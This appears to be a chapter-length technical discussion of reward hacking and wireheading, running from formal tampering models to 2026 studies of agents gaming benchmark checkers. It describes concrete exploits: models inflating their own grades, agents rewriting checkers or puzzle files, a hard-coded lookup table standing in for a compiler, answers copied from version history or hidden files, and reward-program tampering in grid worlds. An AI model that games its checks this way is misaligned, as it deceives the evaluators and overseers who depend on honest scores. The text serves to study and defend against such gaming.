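Africa and Ting model wireheading with a partially observable Markov decision process, in which nobody sees the state directly. Each action leads to a new state *s*′, which produces an observation *o*, such as the readings of the tag sensors. The agent's reward depends only on *o*, while the designers care about *s*′.

An action is *task-focused* if it affects the observation only through the state it leads to:

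*O*(*o* | *s*′, *a*) = *O*(*o* | *s*′)

The left side is the probability of observing *o* when action *a* has led to state *s*′. The right side leaves out the action, and the two are equal when the action affects the observation only through the state. Bringing Ana the drill is task-focused, since the sensors report a drill at her bench only because there is one. A wireheading action breaks the equality. For example, if the robot writes a ten into the log, the log shows ten whatever is on the bench.

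Suppose rewards range from 0 to 1, honest work earns at most 0.8 per step on average, and the robot can tamper in any state to earn 1. With a discount factor of 0.9, a robot that always tampers gets 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, the most any policy can get. A robot that always works honestly gets at most 8. One that works honestly for a single step and then maximises reward gets at most 0.8 + 0.9 × 10 = 9.8, so each honest step lowers its total from that point by at least 0.2.

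Africa and Ting's dominance lemma gives the general result that tampering outscores honest work by at least 1 minus the best honest score, whatever the discount. Making the robot better at its job narrows this gap but closes it only if honest work can earn a perfect score.

This result depends mostly on the proof's assumptions. If writing to the log succeeded only seven times in ten and otherwise earned nothing, its expected reward would be 0.7, and honest work would earn more. The lemma also describes the best possible policy, which training may never reach.

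The condition also depends on what counts as part of the state. If the designers' description of the warehouse includes the position of every tag, moving a tag is an ordinary change of state, so the formula classes it as task-focused. Everitt and colleagues avoid this by considering only the features that matter to the task, which here are the tools that Ana can reach. They point out that a camera with a picture in front of it still shows whatever is in front of it. The picture changes the relation between the camera's image and the objects that the designers wanted to observe.

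### Language models that grade themselves

Africa and Ting tested the lemma on two small language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. The models sorted film reviews into positive and negative, did single-digit arithmetic, and summarised news articles in one sentence. Each training run lasted 500 rounds and used one of three arrangements:

| Arrangement | Does the model grade its own answer? | What sets the reward |
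|---|---|---|
| Control | No | An outside check |
| Honest | Yes | An outside check |
| Self-grade | Yes | The model's own grade |

When the model grades itself, it chooses the observation that determines its reward, so it can tamper by giving itself full marks. On summaries, Llama's reward rose to about 0.95 while its accuracy stayed at about 0.05. With an outside check, its reward and accuracy were both about 0.20. The average grade exceeded accuracy by about 0.92 on summaries and 0.20 on film reviews. Mistral inflated its grades on arithmetic even though its accuracy stayed at 0.75, so a model can do the task and still tamper.

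Unsurprisingly, a model learns to give itself full marks when it is rewarded for doing so. The comparison with the honest arrangement is more useful, because it used the same grading prompt but didn't reward high grades. The models still overrated their summaries by about 0.55, though not their arithmetic or their film reviews. Part of that gap may come from the outside check, which scored summaries by how many words they shared with a reference summary, so a good summary in different words would get a low score.

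Designers should therefore distrust self-reports even when nothing rewards inflating them. Africa and Ting add that a more capable model might inflate its grades to influence whether people deploy it, though their experiment couldn't test this.

### Recording the change

The lemma requires an action that changes the observation without going through the state. Designers can remove such actions by computing the score from the state before and after the work, not from anything the agent reports, and by giving the agent no way to write to the process that records and compares the two states. Every action then satisfies the equation for task-focused actions, so the agent can raise its score only by changing the state. It may still change the state in the wrong way, as when the robot piles ten sets of tools two metres from Ana's bench.

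The same steps work for robots and software agents. The software example in the table comes from AppWorld, a set of simulated everyday apps for testing agents. In it, three coworkers haven't paid their share of a work dinner, and the agent has to send each of them a payment request.

| Step | Robot | Software agent |
|---|---|---|
| Write down the required change and what must stay the same | Ana can pack glass, and Ben's routes and the other benches stay as they are | Three new requests, each to the right person for the right amount, and no other changes |
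| Record the state before | Fixed cameras and a scale record the benches and aisles | A separate program copies the apps' databases |
| Make sure the goal isn't already met | Ana tries to pack a pane and can't | The database contains no such requests |
| Record the state after | The same equipment records again | The program copies the databases again |
| Compare with the required change | Ana tries again | The program matches new requests to people and amounts |
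| Look for unwanted changes | A person walks Ben's routes and checks the other benches | The program counts the new requests and compares everything else |

Checking that the goal isn't already met before an agent starts prevents it from passing by doing nothing. *Davinci-Tool* (2026), a method for generating practice tasks for agents, tests each success condition on the starting state and revises the task if the condition already holds. *Task-State Governance* (2026) deals with agents that operate software through its screens. It requires visible evidence that the agent made the change and never lets an agent certify its own work, because agents often report success too early.

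The checker should also work without the agent's account of what happened. In *StateAct* (2026), a separate checker receives only the task and access to the machine. It doesn't see the agent's plan or its reasons for stopping, so a persuasive explanation can't affect the verdict. It has to find the file or database that the task names, and it rejects evidence that exists only in a side file the agent created. Some checkers do need a record of the run. *Veritas* (2026), a system that writes checkers, divides a checker's possible inputs into the starting state, the agent's messages and actions, and the final state. On τ²-bench, a customer-service test, the checker gets the messages and the database as it was before and after the run.

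The designers can keep the scorer out of the robot's reach by running it on a separate computer where the robot has no account. They can also mount the cameras above the reach of the robot's arm and save the first recording before the robot starts work. The scorer should use its own copies of any programs it depends on, because a robot that can replace those programs can change the score without altering the scorer itself.

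### Changes nobody asked for

People who write checkers tend to focus on the required change. In *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers*, Abrich (2026) took correct runs of agent tasks, altered one thing in each and tested whether the checker detected the change. AppWorld's checkers rejected all 168 runs in which he left work undone or entered a wrong value. But the dinner task's checker passed a run that sent one coworker the same request twice, because it matched each request to its recipient without counting the requests.

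The checkers accepted duplicates in two of the 16 kinds of task that Abrich tested, in all three versions of each. With a count added, they rejected all six duplicates and accepted all six correct runs. In WorkArena, which tests agents on office software, the checker passed all 36 runs in which he filled in a form field that the task didn't mention. A script monitored the form for such changes, but it stored its warning in the web page, which disappeared when the form was submitted.

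Blocking the agent's access to the scorer wouldn't have caught the duplicate request, because the agent never touched the scorer. Three published training methods use the dinner task and would give the duplicate full reward, so training would neither encourage nor correct it. Abrich designed his alterations after reading the checkers' code, so his results show that the gaps exist but not how often agents run into them.

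Nobody can list every unwanted change in advance. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) recommends separately reviewing the whole run for unwanted changes, such as an extra item in a shopping cart. With a database, designers can also list the permitted changes and reject all others. That is harder on a warehouse floor, where people move things all day, so designers have to choose what to monitor.

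### Designs that remove the reason to tamper

Everitt and colleagues don't expect isolation or encryption to hold indefinitely, because a sufficiently capable agent may find a way around most defences. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a security evaluation. METR reported in August that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand the evaluation's scorer.

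Everitt and colleagues therefore look for designs in which the agent gains nothing by tampering. They draw the problem as a *causal influence diagram*, with squares for the agent's decisions, circles for facts about the world, and diamonds for rewards. Solid arrows show what affects what, and dotted arrows show what the agent knows when it decides. An agent can have a reason to influence something only if a path of arrows leads from one of its decisions through that thing to a reward, though such a path doesn't guarantee that the agent has a reason.

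The designers want the robot's actions to affect its score only through the tools on Ana's bench. The robot can tamper with the score by changing the scoring program or by changing how the sensor readings relate to the bench.

Everitt and colleagues illustrate tampering with the reward program in a grid world where the agent should bring diamonds, but not rocks, to a goal area. At first the program rewards rocks instead of diamonds, but it is corrected when the agent visits the user. The agent can also step on two squares that switch the reward for rocks or diamonds between −1 and +1. An ordinary reward-maximising agent sets both rewards to +1 and collects everything.

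One remedy is to make the agent judge every possible future by the program it has now. The robot would then gain nothing by rewriting its program, because it would judge the outcome by today's program and rewriting puts no tools on Ana's bench. Whether the agent accepts correction depends on how it plans. If it takes into account that a new program would change its later behaviour, it will protect the present one. In the grid world, such an agent avoids the user and goes on gathering rocks. If it plans as though the present program will govern all its later actions, it has no reason to avoid correction, so it passes the user and gathers diamonds.

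The other designs change what the reward depends on:

| Design | What the agent maximises | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Direct learning | The intended reward, inferred from what the user says and does | The designers misjudge how users express what they want, and the agent ignores a valid correction |
| Counterfactual reward | The reward program that would exist if the agent had followed a fixed, safe policy | The agent ignores a correction that the user wouldn't have made in that case |
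| History-based reward | A score for the whole history of actions and observations | Nobody can write a program that recognises success from the history |
| Belief-based reward | A score for the agent's own estimate of the state | The program misreads the estimate |

Direct learning and counterfactual rewards protect the reward program. They can give the agent a reason to seek more information about what the user wants. This is usually desirable, but Everitt and colleagues note that the agent might go as far as interrogating the user by force. The history-based and belief-based designs address false readings. If the robot tapes a photograph of a full bench over the camera, it still knows the bench is empty, so a score based on its own estimate doesn't rise.

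These results depend on assumptions, such as that the reward program affects the world only through the agent's actions. That assumption fails if someone reads the program and treats the robot differently because of it. Everitt and colleagues also leave open how to specify a good reward and how to turn the designs into practical training methods.

### How hard agent tests were to cheat in 2026

In 2026, several groups examined checkers that people already use. In *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026) told three leading models to pass 1,968 command-line tasks without doing them. The models couldn't see the checkers' code, but they succeeded on 323 tasks, or 16%. Common weaknesses included answers in files that the agent could read and checks that relied on programs the agent could replace. Because the models were told to cheat,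 the 16% doesn't measure how often models cheat unasked.

Zhong and colleagues' remedy uses three AI agents in turn. A *hacker* tries to pass without doing the task, a *fixer* changes the checker to reject what the hacker found, and a *solver* attempts the task honestly to make sure the checker still accepts real work. The hacker may read the checker's code, which the agents taking the test can't do. Fixers also share repairs between tasks that use the same testing software. The hacker and fixer were Gemini 3 Flash, and stronger models then attacked the repaired checkers.

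| Test | Attack | Success before repair | Success after repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| KernelBench (fast code for graphics chips) | Gemini 3.1 Pro, given published exploits | 62% | 0% |
| KernelBench | Gemini 3.1 Pro, unaided | 76% | 0% |
| KernelBench | Claude Opus 4.7, unaided | 61% | 0% |
| Terminal Bench (77 command-line tasks) | Gemini 3.1 Pro, given published exploits | 50% | 39% |
| Terminal Bench | Gemini 3.1 Pro, unaided | 39% | 17% |

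KernelBench was easier to defend because all its tasks use the same checker. Terminal Bench has many checkers, and a good number of the published exploits still worked.

The repairs also made some checkers too strict. On Terminal Bench, the share of honest attempts that passed fell from 76% to 65%. On KernelBench, Zhong and colleagues replaced the solver with a single reference solution to save effort, and the final checker rejected every honest attempt by both models. A further repair raised acceptance to 98% for Gemini and 92% for Claude without letting any attacks through. Excessive strictness is a particular problem in training because it increases the advantage of exploits over honest work. By the dominance lemma, if the best honest score falls from 0.76 to 0.65, the advantage of any exploit that still works every time grows from 0.24 to 0.35.

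Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026), in *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, studied 3,810 passing runs from ordinary evaluations. They call a pass *unearned* if the agent got credit without demonstrating the intended ability. They count it as a violation only if the run shows how the agent got around the test, that it did so knowingly, and that this affected the grade or was meant to. For example, one agent wrote seven working tests but put them in a new file instead of the one the task required. Its pass was unearned because the checker was weak, but it was not a violation.

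On SWE-Bench Pro, a test of software repair, the share of passed tasks with a violation rose from 24% for Claude Opus 4.7 to 73% for Claude Fable 5, then fell to 11% for Fable 5.1. For OpenAI's models, it rose from 2% for GPT-5.1 to 68% for GPT-5.6 Sol, then fell to 0% for GPT-6 Astra. In most violations, agents used the project's version history, which still contained the official fix. Luo and colleagues don't attribute the recent fall to better alignment, because the runs differed in whether agents could access that history or the internet.

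Luo and colleagues' repairs show how hard it is to confirm that a weakness is gone. In one task, they blocked the recorded route to a hidden test, and the old exploit stopped working. But another readable copy remained on the system, and the problem emerged only when an agent read that copy in one of seven new attempts. In another task, three models had passed by downloading a description of a robot that they were supposed to reconstruct. After the researchers cut off internet access, each model made three new attempts, and only one of the nine passed. The evidence covers only three repaired tasks, but it supports testing a repaired scorer with new attempts as well as old exploits.

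Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, treat the whole test as the thing to examine. A test has *protocol validity* if an agent needs the intended ability to score well. They group the weaknesses by what the agent can reach, and match each to a control:

| What the agent can reach | Control |
|---|---|
| Published answers | Remove clues to the source and choose solutions that nobody can look up |
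| Hidden files used for grading | Store them on a physically separate system |
| Patterns in how the test generates problems | Hide or vary the settings |
| Feedback that reveals the target | Limit the feedback |
| The scoring process | Check what the agent submits, reset the system between runs, and attack the scorer before using it |

Shao and colleagues examined 2,385 runs from 15 benchmarks. They found the problem in 67.0% of runs on Frontier Science, a set of research questions, and in 24 of 36 runs on AutoLab. No other group of runs exceeded 22%, even though they had selected some groups because the runs looked suspicious. In five cases, they could compare the score with and without the shortcut, which added between 0.45 and 1.00 on a scale from 0 to 1. The largest gain came from a test that gave full marks to an empty submission.

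The automated judge behind these figures probably undercounts. In a hand-labelled sample of Frontier Science runs, it missed 9 of 38 copied answers and wrongly flagged 2 of 12 genuine ones. In most of the Frontier Science cases, the agent found the paper that a question came from and copied the solution, without tampering with anything. A checker that sees only the final answer can't tell whether the agent copied it or worked it out.

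### The sensors between state and score

The score is based on the output of cameras, scales and tags, so recording the warehouse's state moves the problem from the robot's report to the sensors. For a software agent, the gap between the recorded state and the actual one is often smaller, because the database may be what the task is meant to change.

Giving the scorer its own sensors, separate from the robot's, has a drawback. Everitt and colleagues point out that an agent that shares its observations with the scorer may need them to navigate, which gives it a reason to keep them accurate. A robot that navigates with its own camera loses nothing by covering the scorer's. The designers still need separate sensors to prevent easier forms of tampering, so they should check the scorer's sensors by hand.

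The dominance lemma gives an idea of how often people need to check. Suppose the robot gets 1 for a shift in which it tampers, and 0 if a person counts Ana's tools and discovers the tampering. If people check a fraction *p* of shifts, tampering scores 1 − *p* on average. Honest work scores 0.8, so people need to check more than one shift in five. If the robot instead gets −4 when it is caught, tampering scores 1 − 5*p* on average, and checking more than one shift in 25 is enough. This assumes that the count always exposes tampering and that the robot can't predict which shifts people will check.

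### A correct result by a forbidden route

The robot might bring Ana the drill by driving through a walkway while Ben is in it. If nobody gets hurt, the recordings from before and after the trip are the same as if the robot had gone around the walkway. Zhong and colleagues describe a software task with the same problem, in which the agent must overwrite a file several times before deleting it. Ordinary deletion leaves the same visible state inside the test environment, so no checker there can detect whether the agent followed the instruction.

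The designers therefore have to record events during the run as well as the states at its start and end. *V³AST-Bench* (2026), a safety test for coding agents, counts verified harm even if the agent later puts everything back. It also does not treat missing evidence as proof of safety. In the warehouse, a sensor in the walkway could log every time the robot enters while somebody is there. This works only for routes that the designers thought to forbid, and the sensor needs the same protection from the robot as the rest of the scorer.

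### When an advisor takes over and no state changes

In Oberman's example, an advisor advises a person to choose an easy task over a hard one. The person follows this advice with probability ε and otherwise takes the hard task. No record of states can show the advisor's influence, because the situation afterwards is the same either way.

Oberman measures the advisor's influence by *total variation*, the largest difference the advisor makes to the probability of any event. If ε is 0.5, the chance that the person picks the easy task rises from 0 to 0.5, so the influence on actions is 0.5. The same next state is certain with or without the advisor, so the influence on states is 0, even when ε reaches 1 and the advisor makes every choice. Oberman therefore measures influence on the action and the next state together.

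Doing a hard task usually leaves some trace, which designers could include by making the state more detailed. But the added detail doesn't help them determine who made a decision. Ben's goods reach the dock by route 2, and he and the goods occupy the same positions, whether he chose the route himself or followed the lamp. To measure how much the lamp influences his choice, the designers could ask him to write down his intended route before it lights, then compare that with the route he takes.

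## Testing on task families kept out of training

A scorer that the robot can't touch still measures only the tasks it covers. Suppose the robot trains for a month on Ana's ten jobs, and the scorer records a success rate of 90%. The robot may have learned how to equip a workbench, or it may have learned ten routines that work at Ana's bench and nowhere else. The score is 90% either way, so the designers need tasks that they never used in training. (The warehouse numbers in this section are again invented.)

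### Instances, families and scoring methods

Designers can keep some instances of the robot's practice tasks, whole families of related tasks, or a scoring method out of training. Testing with each exposes a different kind of gaming.

| Held out | Warehouse example | Gaming it exposes | Gaming it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instances | Glass orders in new sizes | Memorised answers | Tricks that work throughout the family |
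| Families | Upholstery, after training on packing and mending | Tricks tied to the practised kinds of task | Tricks that work on every kind of task |
| Scoring methods | Ana tries the job, after training on tag sensors | Tricks that exploit the training check | Tricks that fool both checks |

A video-game experiment shows why testing on new instances of the training tasks isn't enough. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on CoinRun, where the player gets past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. Testing on new levels built the same way would not have revealed whether the agents were seeking the coin or running right, because both led to the coin. When the researchers put the coin in random places, the agents generally ignored it and ran skilfully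 to the end. Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem.

*Knowledge Transfer Between Simple Discrete Worlds* (Gangloff and Hůla, 2026) measured how a model's accuracy depends on what is new in a task. They trained a small model on Sudoku-like puzzles from 500 "worlds", each with its own combination of rules. One version of the model got a symbolic description of the rules, another got two solved puzzles, and a third got no information about the rules.

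| What is new in the test | Rules described | Two solved puzzles | No information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the puzzle | 99.2% | 95.2% | 60.5% |
| The combination of familiar rules | 98.5% | 95.4% | 65.4% |
| A pairing of rules never seen together | 67.6% | 82.3% | 63.1% |
| A rule whose parts never appeared together | 34.6% | 65.0% | 52.1% |

The rows come from three different training sets, so they don't form a single curve. Still, testing only on new puzzles would have made the version with described rules look like the best of the three, yet on unfamiliar rules it did worse than the version given no information about the rules. Gangloff and Hůla suggest that the model came to rely on the description, because a model that always has it can solve the puzzles without working out the rules from the grid.

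These models failed because the rules were unfamiliar. They had no way to influence the check, so they could not have gamed it. A large gap between training and held-out scores is therefore a reason to investigate, but it does not prove reward hacking. Langosco and colleagues use the agent's behaviour to distinguish two explanations. An agent that falls into a pit has lost its ability in the new setting, while one that runs expertly past the coin has kept its ability but is pursuing the wrong goal.

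### Dividing the tasks

The designers can set up a family-level test in five steps.

1. **List the skill and the likely shortcuts for each task.** Packing glass takes careful handling. A likely shortcut is to leave the tools where the sensors count them but Ana can't reach them.
2. **Group tasks that share a skill or a shortcut.** Packing glass and packing china need the same skill. Mending pallets and building crates need different skills, but if a robot can pass both by parking the clamp beside the bench, they belong together.
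3. **Assign whole families at random** to training, tuning or the final test.
4. **Use the tuning families for decisions**, such as which settings to keep. Nobody runs the final families until the robot is finished.
5. **Report the training score, the held-out score and the gap**, for the trained robot and for the robot as it was before training.

Sometimes every task shares a shortcut, for example when all the checks rely on the same tags. Step 2 would then put all the tasks in one family. The designers should leave that shortcut out of the grouping and test for it with a different scoring method.

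Splitting by task instead of by family can completely hide a shortcut. *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) includes a prediction problem with such a shortcut. Each row of data belongs to an entity, such as a user or a device, and the number to predict is the sum of a part that depends on the row's features, an offset specific to the entity, and noise. The offset is unrelated to the features, so a model that uses only the features can't predict it. If the same entities appear in the training and test data, an agent can estimate the offset from an entity's average in the training data, but this doesn't work for new entities. In the warehouse, a random split of tasks would put some glass orders in training and others in the test, so a robot could pass with habits that work only for glass.

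Evaluators need the robot's scores from before training because the held-out families may be harder. Suppose the robot succeeded on 50% of tasks in the training families and 40% in the held-out ones before training, and on 90% and 60% afterwards. The gap is now 30 points, but 10 of those were there before training. Training added 40 points on the training families and 20 on the held-out ones, so half of the improvement carried over.

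### What 20 families of ten tasks can tell

Suppose the final test contains 20 families of ten tasks, and the robot succeeds on 60% of the 200. If the tasks were independent, the standard error would be √(0.6 × 0.4/200), or 3.5 percentage points. But a robot that can pack one pane of glass can probably pack another, so ten glass-packing tasks give the designers less information than ten unrelated tasks.

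The correction depends on ρ, the correlation between the results of two tasks in the same family. If each result has variance σ², the total for *m* tasks has variance *m*σ² from the tasks themselves and *m*(*m* − 1)ρσ² from the pairs. Dividing by *m*² gives the variance of the family's average:

variance = (σ²/*m*) × [1 + (*m* − 1)ρ]

Survey statisticians call the factor in square brackets the *design effect*. With ten tasks per family and a ρ of 0.3, it is 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7. The 200 tasks therefore carry as much information as about 54 independent tasks (200/3.7). The standard error is √(0.24/54), or 6.7 percentage points, and the 95% interval runs from about 47% to 73%.

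| Families | Tasks in each | Equivalent independent tasks | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | 54 | 6.7 |
| 20 | 100 | 65 | 6.1 |
| 40 | 5 | 91 | 5.1 |
| 100 | 2 | 154 | 3.9 |

Spreading the original 200 tasks over more families would help a lot, while writing 1,800 more for the same 20 families would barely help. However, inventing a new family takes more work than inventing another glass order.

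In practice, nobody knows ρ in advance, but the designers can find the standard error without it by computing each family's success rate and dividing the standard deviation of the 20 rates by √20. If that standard deviation is 30 points, the standard error is again 6.7 points.

The gap between the training and held-out scores is less certain than either score. If both scores have a standard error of 6.7 points, the standard error of the gap is 6.7 × √2, or about 9 points, so a gap of 15 points could easily be due to chance. Comparing two robots on the same families is usually more precise, because a family that is hard for one tends to be hard for the other.

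### How repeated use wears out a test

Choosing between versions of the robot by their held-out scores brings back regressional Goodhart. If 20 versions all have a true success rate of 60% and each score has a standard error of 6.7 points, the highest score will average about 72% purely by luck.

Designers can allow for this kind of luck if they fix the list of versions before testing any of them. For *k* versions and *n* independent tasks, the chance that any score is wrong by more than ε is at most 2*k* × e^(−2ε²*n*). With 1,000 tasks and 95% confidence, the margin of error is 4.3 percentage points for one version and only 6.4 for a hundred.

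The bound fails once the designers look at a score, change the robot and test it again. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues explain in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) that each new version then depends on earlier answers from the same data, so the data no longer give an independent check. For example, the designers might try hundreds of random adjustments and keep every one that raises the held-out score. Each adjustment they keep fits some quirk of those tasks, and together they can raise the score a lot without improving the robot.

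Machine-learning competitions have the same problem, since entrants submit repeatedly and see their scores on a public leaderboard. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, note that when the organiser reports every score, as the competition site Kaggle did, the error in those scores can grow with the square root of the number of submissions. Their method reports a new score only if it beats the entrant's previous best by a set margin, and rounds it to the nearest multiple of that margin. Otherwise, it repeats the previous best. With a margin of five points and a previous best of 60%, the leaderboard shows 60% for a submission that scores 63%, and 65% for one that scores 66%.

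The entrant therefore can't see small lucky gains or build on them. Blum and Hardt prove that the error on the best score is at most on the order of (log *k*/*n*)^(1/3), however the entrant chooses the *k* submissions. On submissions from a Kaggle competition, the method produced nearly the same ranking as Kaggle's, but entrants in that competition had overfitted little. The protection also weakens if one person uses several accounts. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the data needed for a given accuracy grow in proportion to the number of accounts.

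Dwork and colleagues' method, Thresholdout, compares a result on the training data with the same result on the held-out data. If the two are close, the analyst learns only that they are close. If not, the analyst gets the held-out result with noise added. The number of questions Thresholdout can answer grows exponentially with the size of the held-out set, as long as the number of times the analyst overfits grows no faster than the square of that size.

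They also give a simple counting argument for revealing as little as possible. If the answers so far amount to *b* bits, there are at most 2^*b* possible sequences of answers, and so at most 2^*b* analyses that could come next. The risk that the next analysis misleads is therefore at most 2^*b* times the risk for an analysis fixed in advance. Ten pass-or-fail answers can raise a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of at most 1,024, to about one in a thousand. Ten scores reported to several decimal places reveal far more bits, so the limit on the risk is much looser.

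These guarantees assume many independent data points, so they are weak with only 20 families. The designers can still apply the principle by reporting only clear improvements on the tuning families and testing on the final families only once. If they then change the robot, the final families become tuning families, and another final test needs new families. Gangloff and Hůla used the same puzzles to choose which saved version of each model to keep and to measure accuracy on new puzzles in familiar worlds, so the 99.2% may be slightly too high.

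### SpecBench: passing every test the agent can see

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gives coding agents 30 programming projects, from a parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating-system kernel of about 110,000. The agent sees a specification and tests that each check one feature, while hidden tests check features in combination. For a database, the visible tests check selecting rows, joining tables and grouping results separately, and a hidden test requires all three in one query. The specification requires these combinations to work. Both sets of tests apply to the same project, so SpecBench holds out a scoring method rather than a task family.

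The hidden tests distinguished the agents from one another, but the visible tests barely did, because in most settings the agents passed nearly all of them. Claude Code, for example, scored 43 to 48 points lower on the hidden tests than on the visible ones with each of three methods of searching for better programs. This gap tended to be larger for larger projects. The 90th percentile of the gap across runs grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in code, though the fit was loose (R² = 0.21).

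In one run, OpenAI's Codex had to write a compiler for the programming language C. It put the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored the results in a 2,900-line lookup table. The lookup table passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, Codex had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search program ranked candidates by their visible score, so it chose the lookup table.

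Such deliberate exploits were rare. More often, an agent built features that worked separately but failed together. One database passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones, because its grouping code couldn't find columns that its joining code had added. Zhao and colleagues count the whole gap between visible and hidden test results as reward hacking, though they acknowledge that the agent wasn't deliberately exploiting the tests in this case. Their label fits a definition based on results, but it groups incompetence with cheating, which needs a different fix.

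Zhao and colleagues made the visible tests more thorough by letting agents see some tests of combined features. The gap fell from 35 points to 9 on the database project but rose by 25 points on the C compiler. The database result is also imprecise, because that project has only 11 hidden tests, each worth about nine points.

An earlier study by the same group, printed in the paper's appendix, used a more realistic hidden score. Agents had to speed up small pieces of code for graphics chips. The visible score measured how fast each piece ran by itself, and the hidden score measured how fast a whole AI model trained with it. In 73.8% of cases, the visible score improved and the hidden one didn't. The gap between the success rates on the two scores grew from 26.4 percentage points after ten rounds of optimisation to 57.8 after a hundred, as Goodhart's law would suggest.

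### When both sides share a blind spot

Zhao and colleagues also tested a C compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 had written under continuous human supervision. Its developers had relied on a respected suite of more than 900 test programs, and the compiler passed them all. On SpecBench, it passed 97.8% of the visible tests and 83.3% of the hidden ones. Nearly all of the difference arose because the compiler accepted faulty programs that it should have rejected. The suite used in its development had never tested for this.

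The compiler passed more than 97% of the hidden tests on valid programs that combined features. If the hidden tests had left out faulty programs too, the gap between the two scores would have almost disappeared, even though the compiler would still have had the flaw. A gap reveals a flaw only when the flaw affects the two scores differently.

Testing on held-out families can also miss cheating. A robot that has learned to move tags instead of tools can do it as easily for upholstery as for glass. It then scores 100% on both the practised and the new families, so the gap is zero. Each held-out family therefore also needs a check that training never used, such as Ana trying the job herself. Repeated attacks on the checker, as in Zhong and colleagues' experiments, help for the same reason.

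### BAITBENCH: gaps with and without gaming

SpecBench's researchers had to inspect programs to find out why they failed, so the benchmark can't easily separate gaming from failure. Prasad and colleagues made the two easier to separate in BAITBENCH by planting the shortcuts themselves and removing them from the hidden data. One of its three prediction problems is the lookup by entity described above. In another, the training data contain near-copies of the test rows, with the same answers. In the third, the labels are coin flips, so only gaming or luck can raise accuracy above 50%.

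Seven agents each attempted 180 tasks. The agents could see the test answers in a file but were told to use them only through the scoring program. Two AI judges labelled an average of 57.1% of the submitted solutions as reward hacking. The rate was 82.5% for the entity problem, 72.5% for the near-copies and 16.3% for the coin flips.

| Measure | Judged as hacking? | Median gap | Share with a worse hidden score |
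|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Yes | 0.250 | 96.3% |
| Accuracy | No | 0.005 | 69.4% |
| Prediction error | Yes | 1.005 | 100.0% |
| Prediction error | No | 0.012 | 72.4% |

Solutions judged honest also did worse on the hidden data about 70% of the time, but only slightly, so the size of the gap is more informative than its existence. The comparison is partly circular because the judges saw the hidden scores when they decided what counted as hacking, so Prasad and colleagues describe it as a check that the labels are coherent. The comparison also requires designers to know the shortcut well enough to remove it, so it can't be used for shortcuts they haven't thought of.

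In at least 88% of the cases where both judges found hacking, six of the seven agents named the shortcut they were taking or questioned the method. Adding a rule against such shortcuts to the instructions lowered the average hacking rate only from 60.2% to 54.0%.

### Countdown-Code: does learned gaming spread?

If gaming learned on one task family carries over to others, it may also affect a family kept out of training. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) tested this with an arithmetic puzzle in which a model must combine given numbers to reach a target. The model can change both the file that contains the puzzle and the file that contains the program for checking the answer. The proxy is whether the check passes, and the true reward is whether the answer solves the original puzzle.

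The researchers collected about 16,000 solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini and kept those that passed the check. About 1.2% of these were cheats that passed because o4-mini had changed the puzzle or the checker. The researchers trained smaller models to imitate the whole collection, then trained them further by reinforcement learning on new puzzles, with the proxy as the main reward.

Without the imitation step, only two of eight models learned to cheat. With it, two previously honest models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, cheated in over 96% of their final answers. When the researchers first removed the cheats from the collection, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct hardly cheated and solved about 78% of the puzzles.

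Khalifa and colleagues then tested the models on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems not used in this training. They showed the models up to three tests per problem and hid the rest. An AI monitor flagged solutions as cheating if they copied expected answers from the visible tests or returned fixed values. Passing the visible tests but failing the hidden ones wasn't enough to count, since ordinary mistakes can have the same result. Among solutions that passed the visible tests, the share flagged as cheating rose from 4% to 41% for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and from 3% to 38% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The monitor agreed moderately to substantially with human labels, so the exact rates are uncertain, but the increase is large.

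The form of cheating also changed. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had learned to make the checker approve everything on the arithmetic puzzles, but on HumanEval the models copied answers from the tests. A monitor built to detect only altered checkers would have missed the copying. Designers who test the robot on new task families should therefore look for any way of passing without doing the job, not only the trick they saw in training.

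### Logging the use of planted shortcuts

In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) add a set of files to simple text games and plant shortcuts in them. In a word-guessing game, for example, one file contains the secret word, and a bug makes the game's program accept shorter words. Software records when a model opens the file or uses the bug, so the researchers can measure gaming without comparing scores. In two-player games, a model can read its opponent's instructions or insert text into what the opponent sees.

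Twelve models each played three-game series in 21 settings. On average, they used a planted shortcut at least once in 17.2% of the series. The rate was 34.8% for bugs, 17.5% for reading the opponent's instructions, 12.7% for hidden solutions and 3.8% for inserting text. A model's use of one kind of shortcut poorly predicted its use of another. GPT-5.4 never opened a hidden solution but exploited bugs in 28% of series, while GLM-5.1 read its opponent's instructions in 60% and inserted text in 5.7%.

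Test length also mattered. In series of ten word-guessing games, models often played several games before first using the shortcut, and then almost always used it again. A one-game test would miss much of this behaviour, just as short sessions can hide how the advisor in Oberman's model cultivates reliance.

Software logs each use of a planted shortcut, so evaluators can't mistake ordinary failure for gaming. Intent is harder to establish because, as Roth and colleagues acknowledge, a model may open a file out of curiosity or trigger a bug by accident. The method also detects only planted shortcuts. In the warehouse, the designers could leave a set of loose tags beside a bench and log whether the robot moves them, which would be useful evidence about tags but much weaker evidence about other shortcuts.

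### Do stronger models game less?

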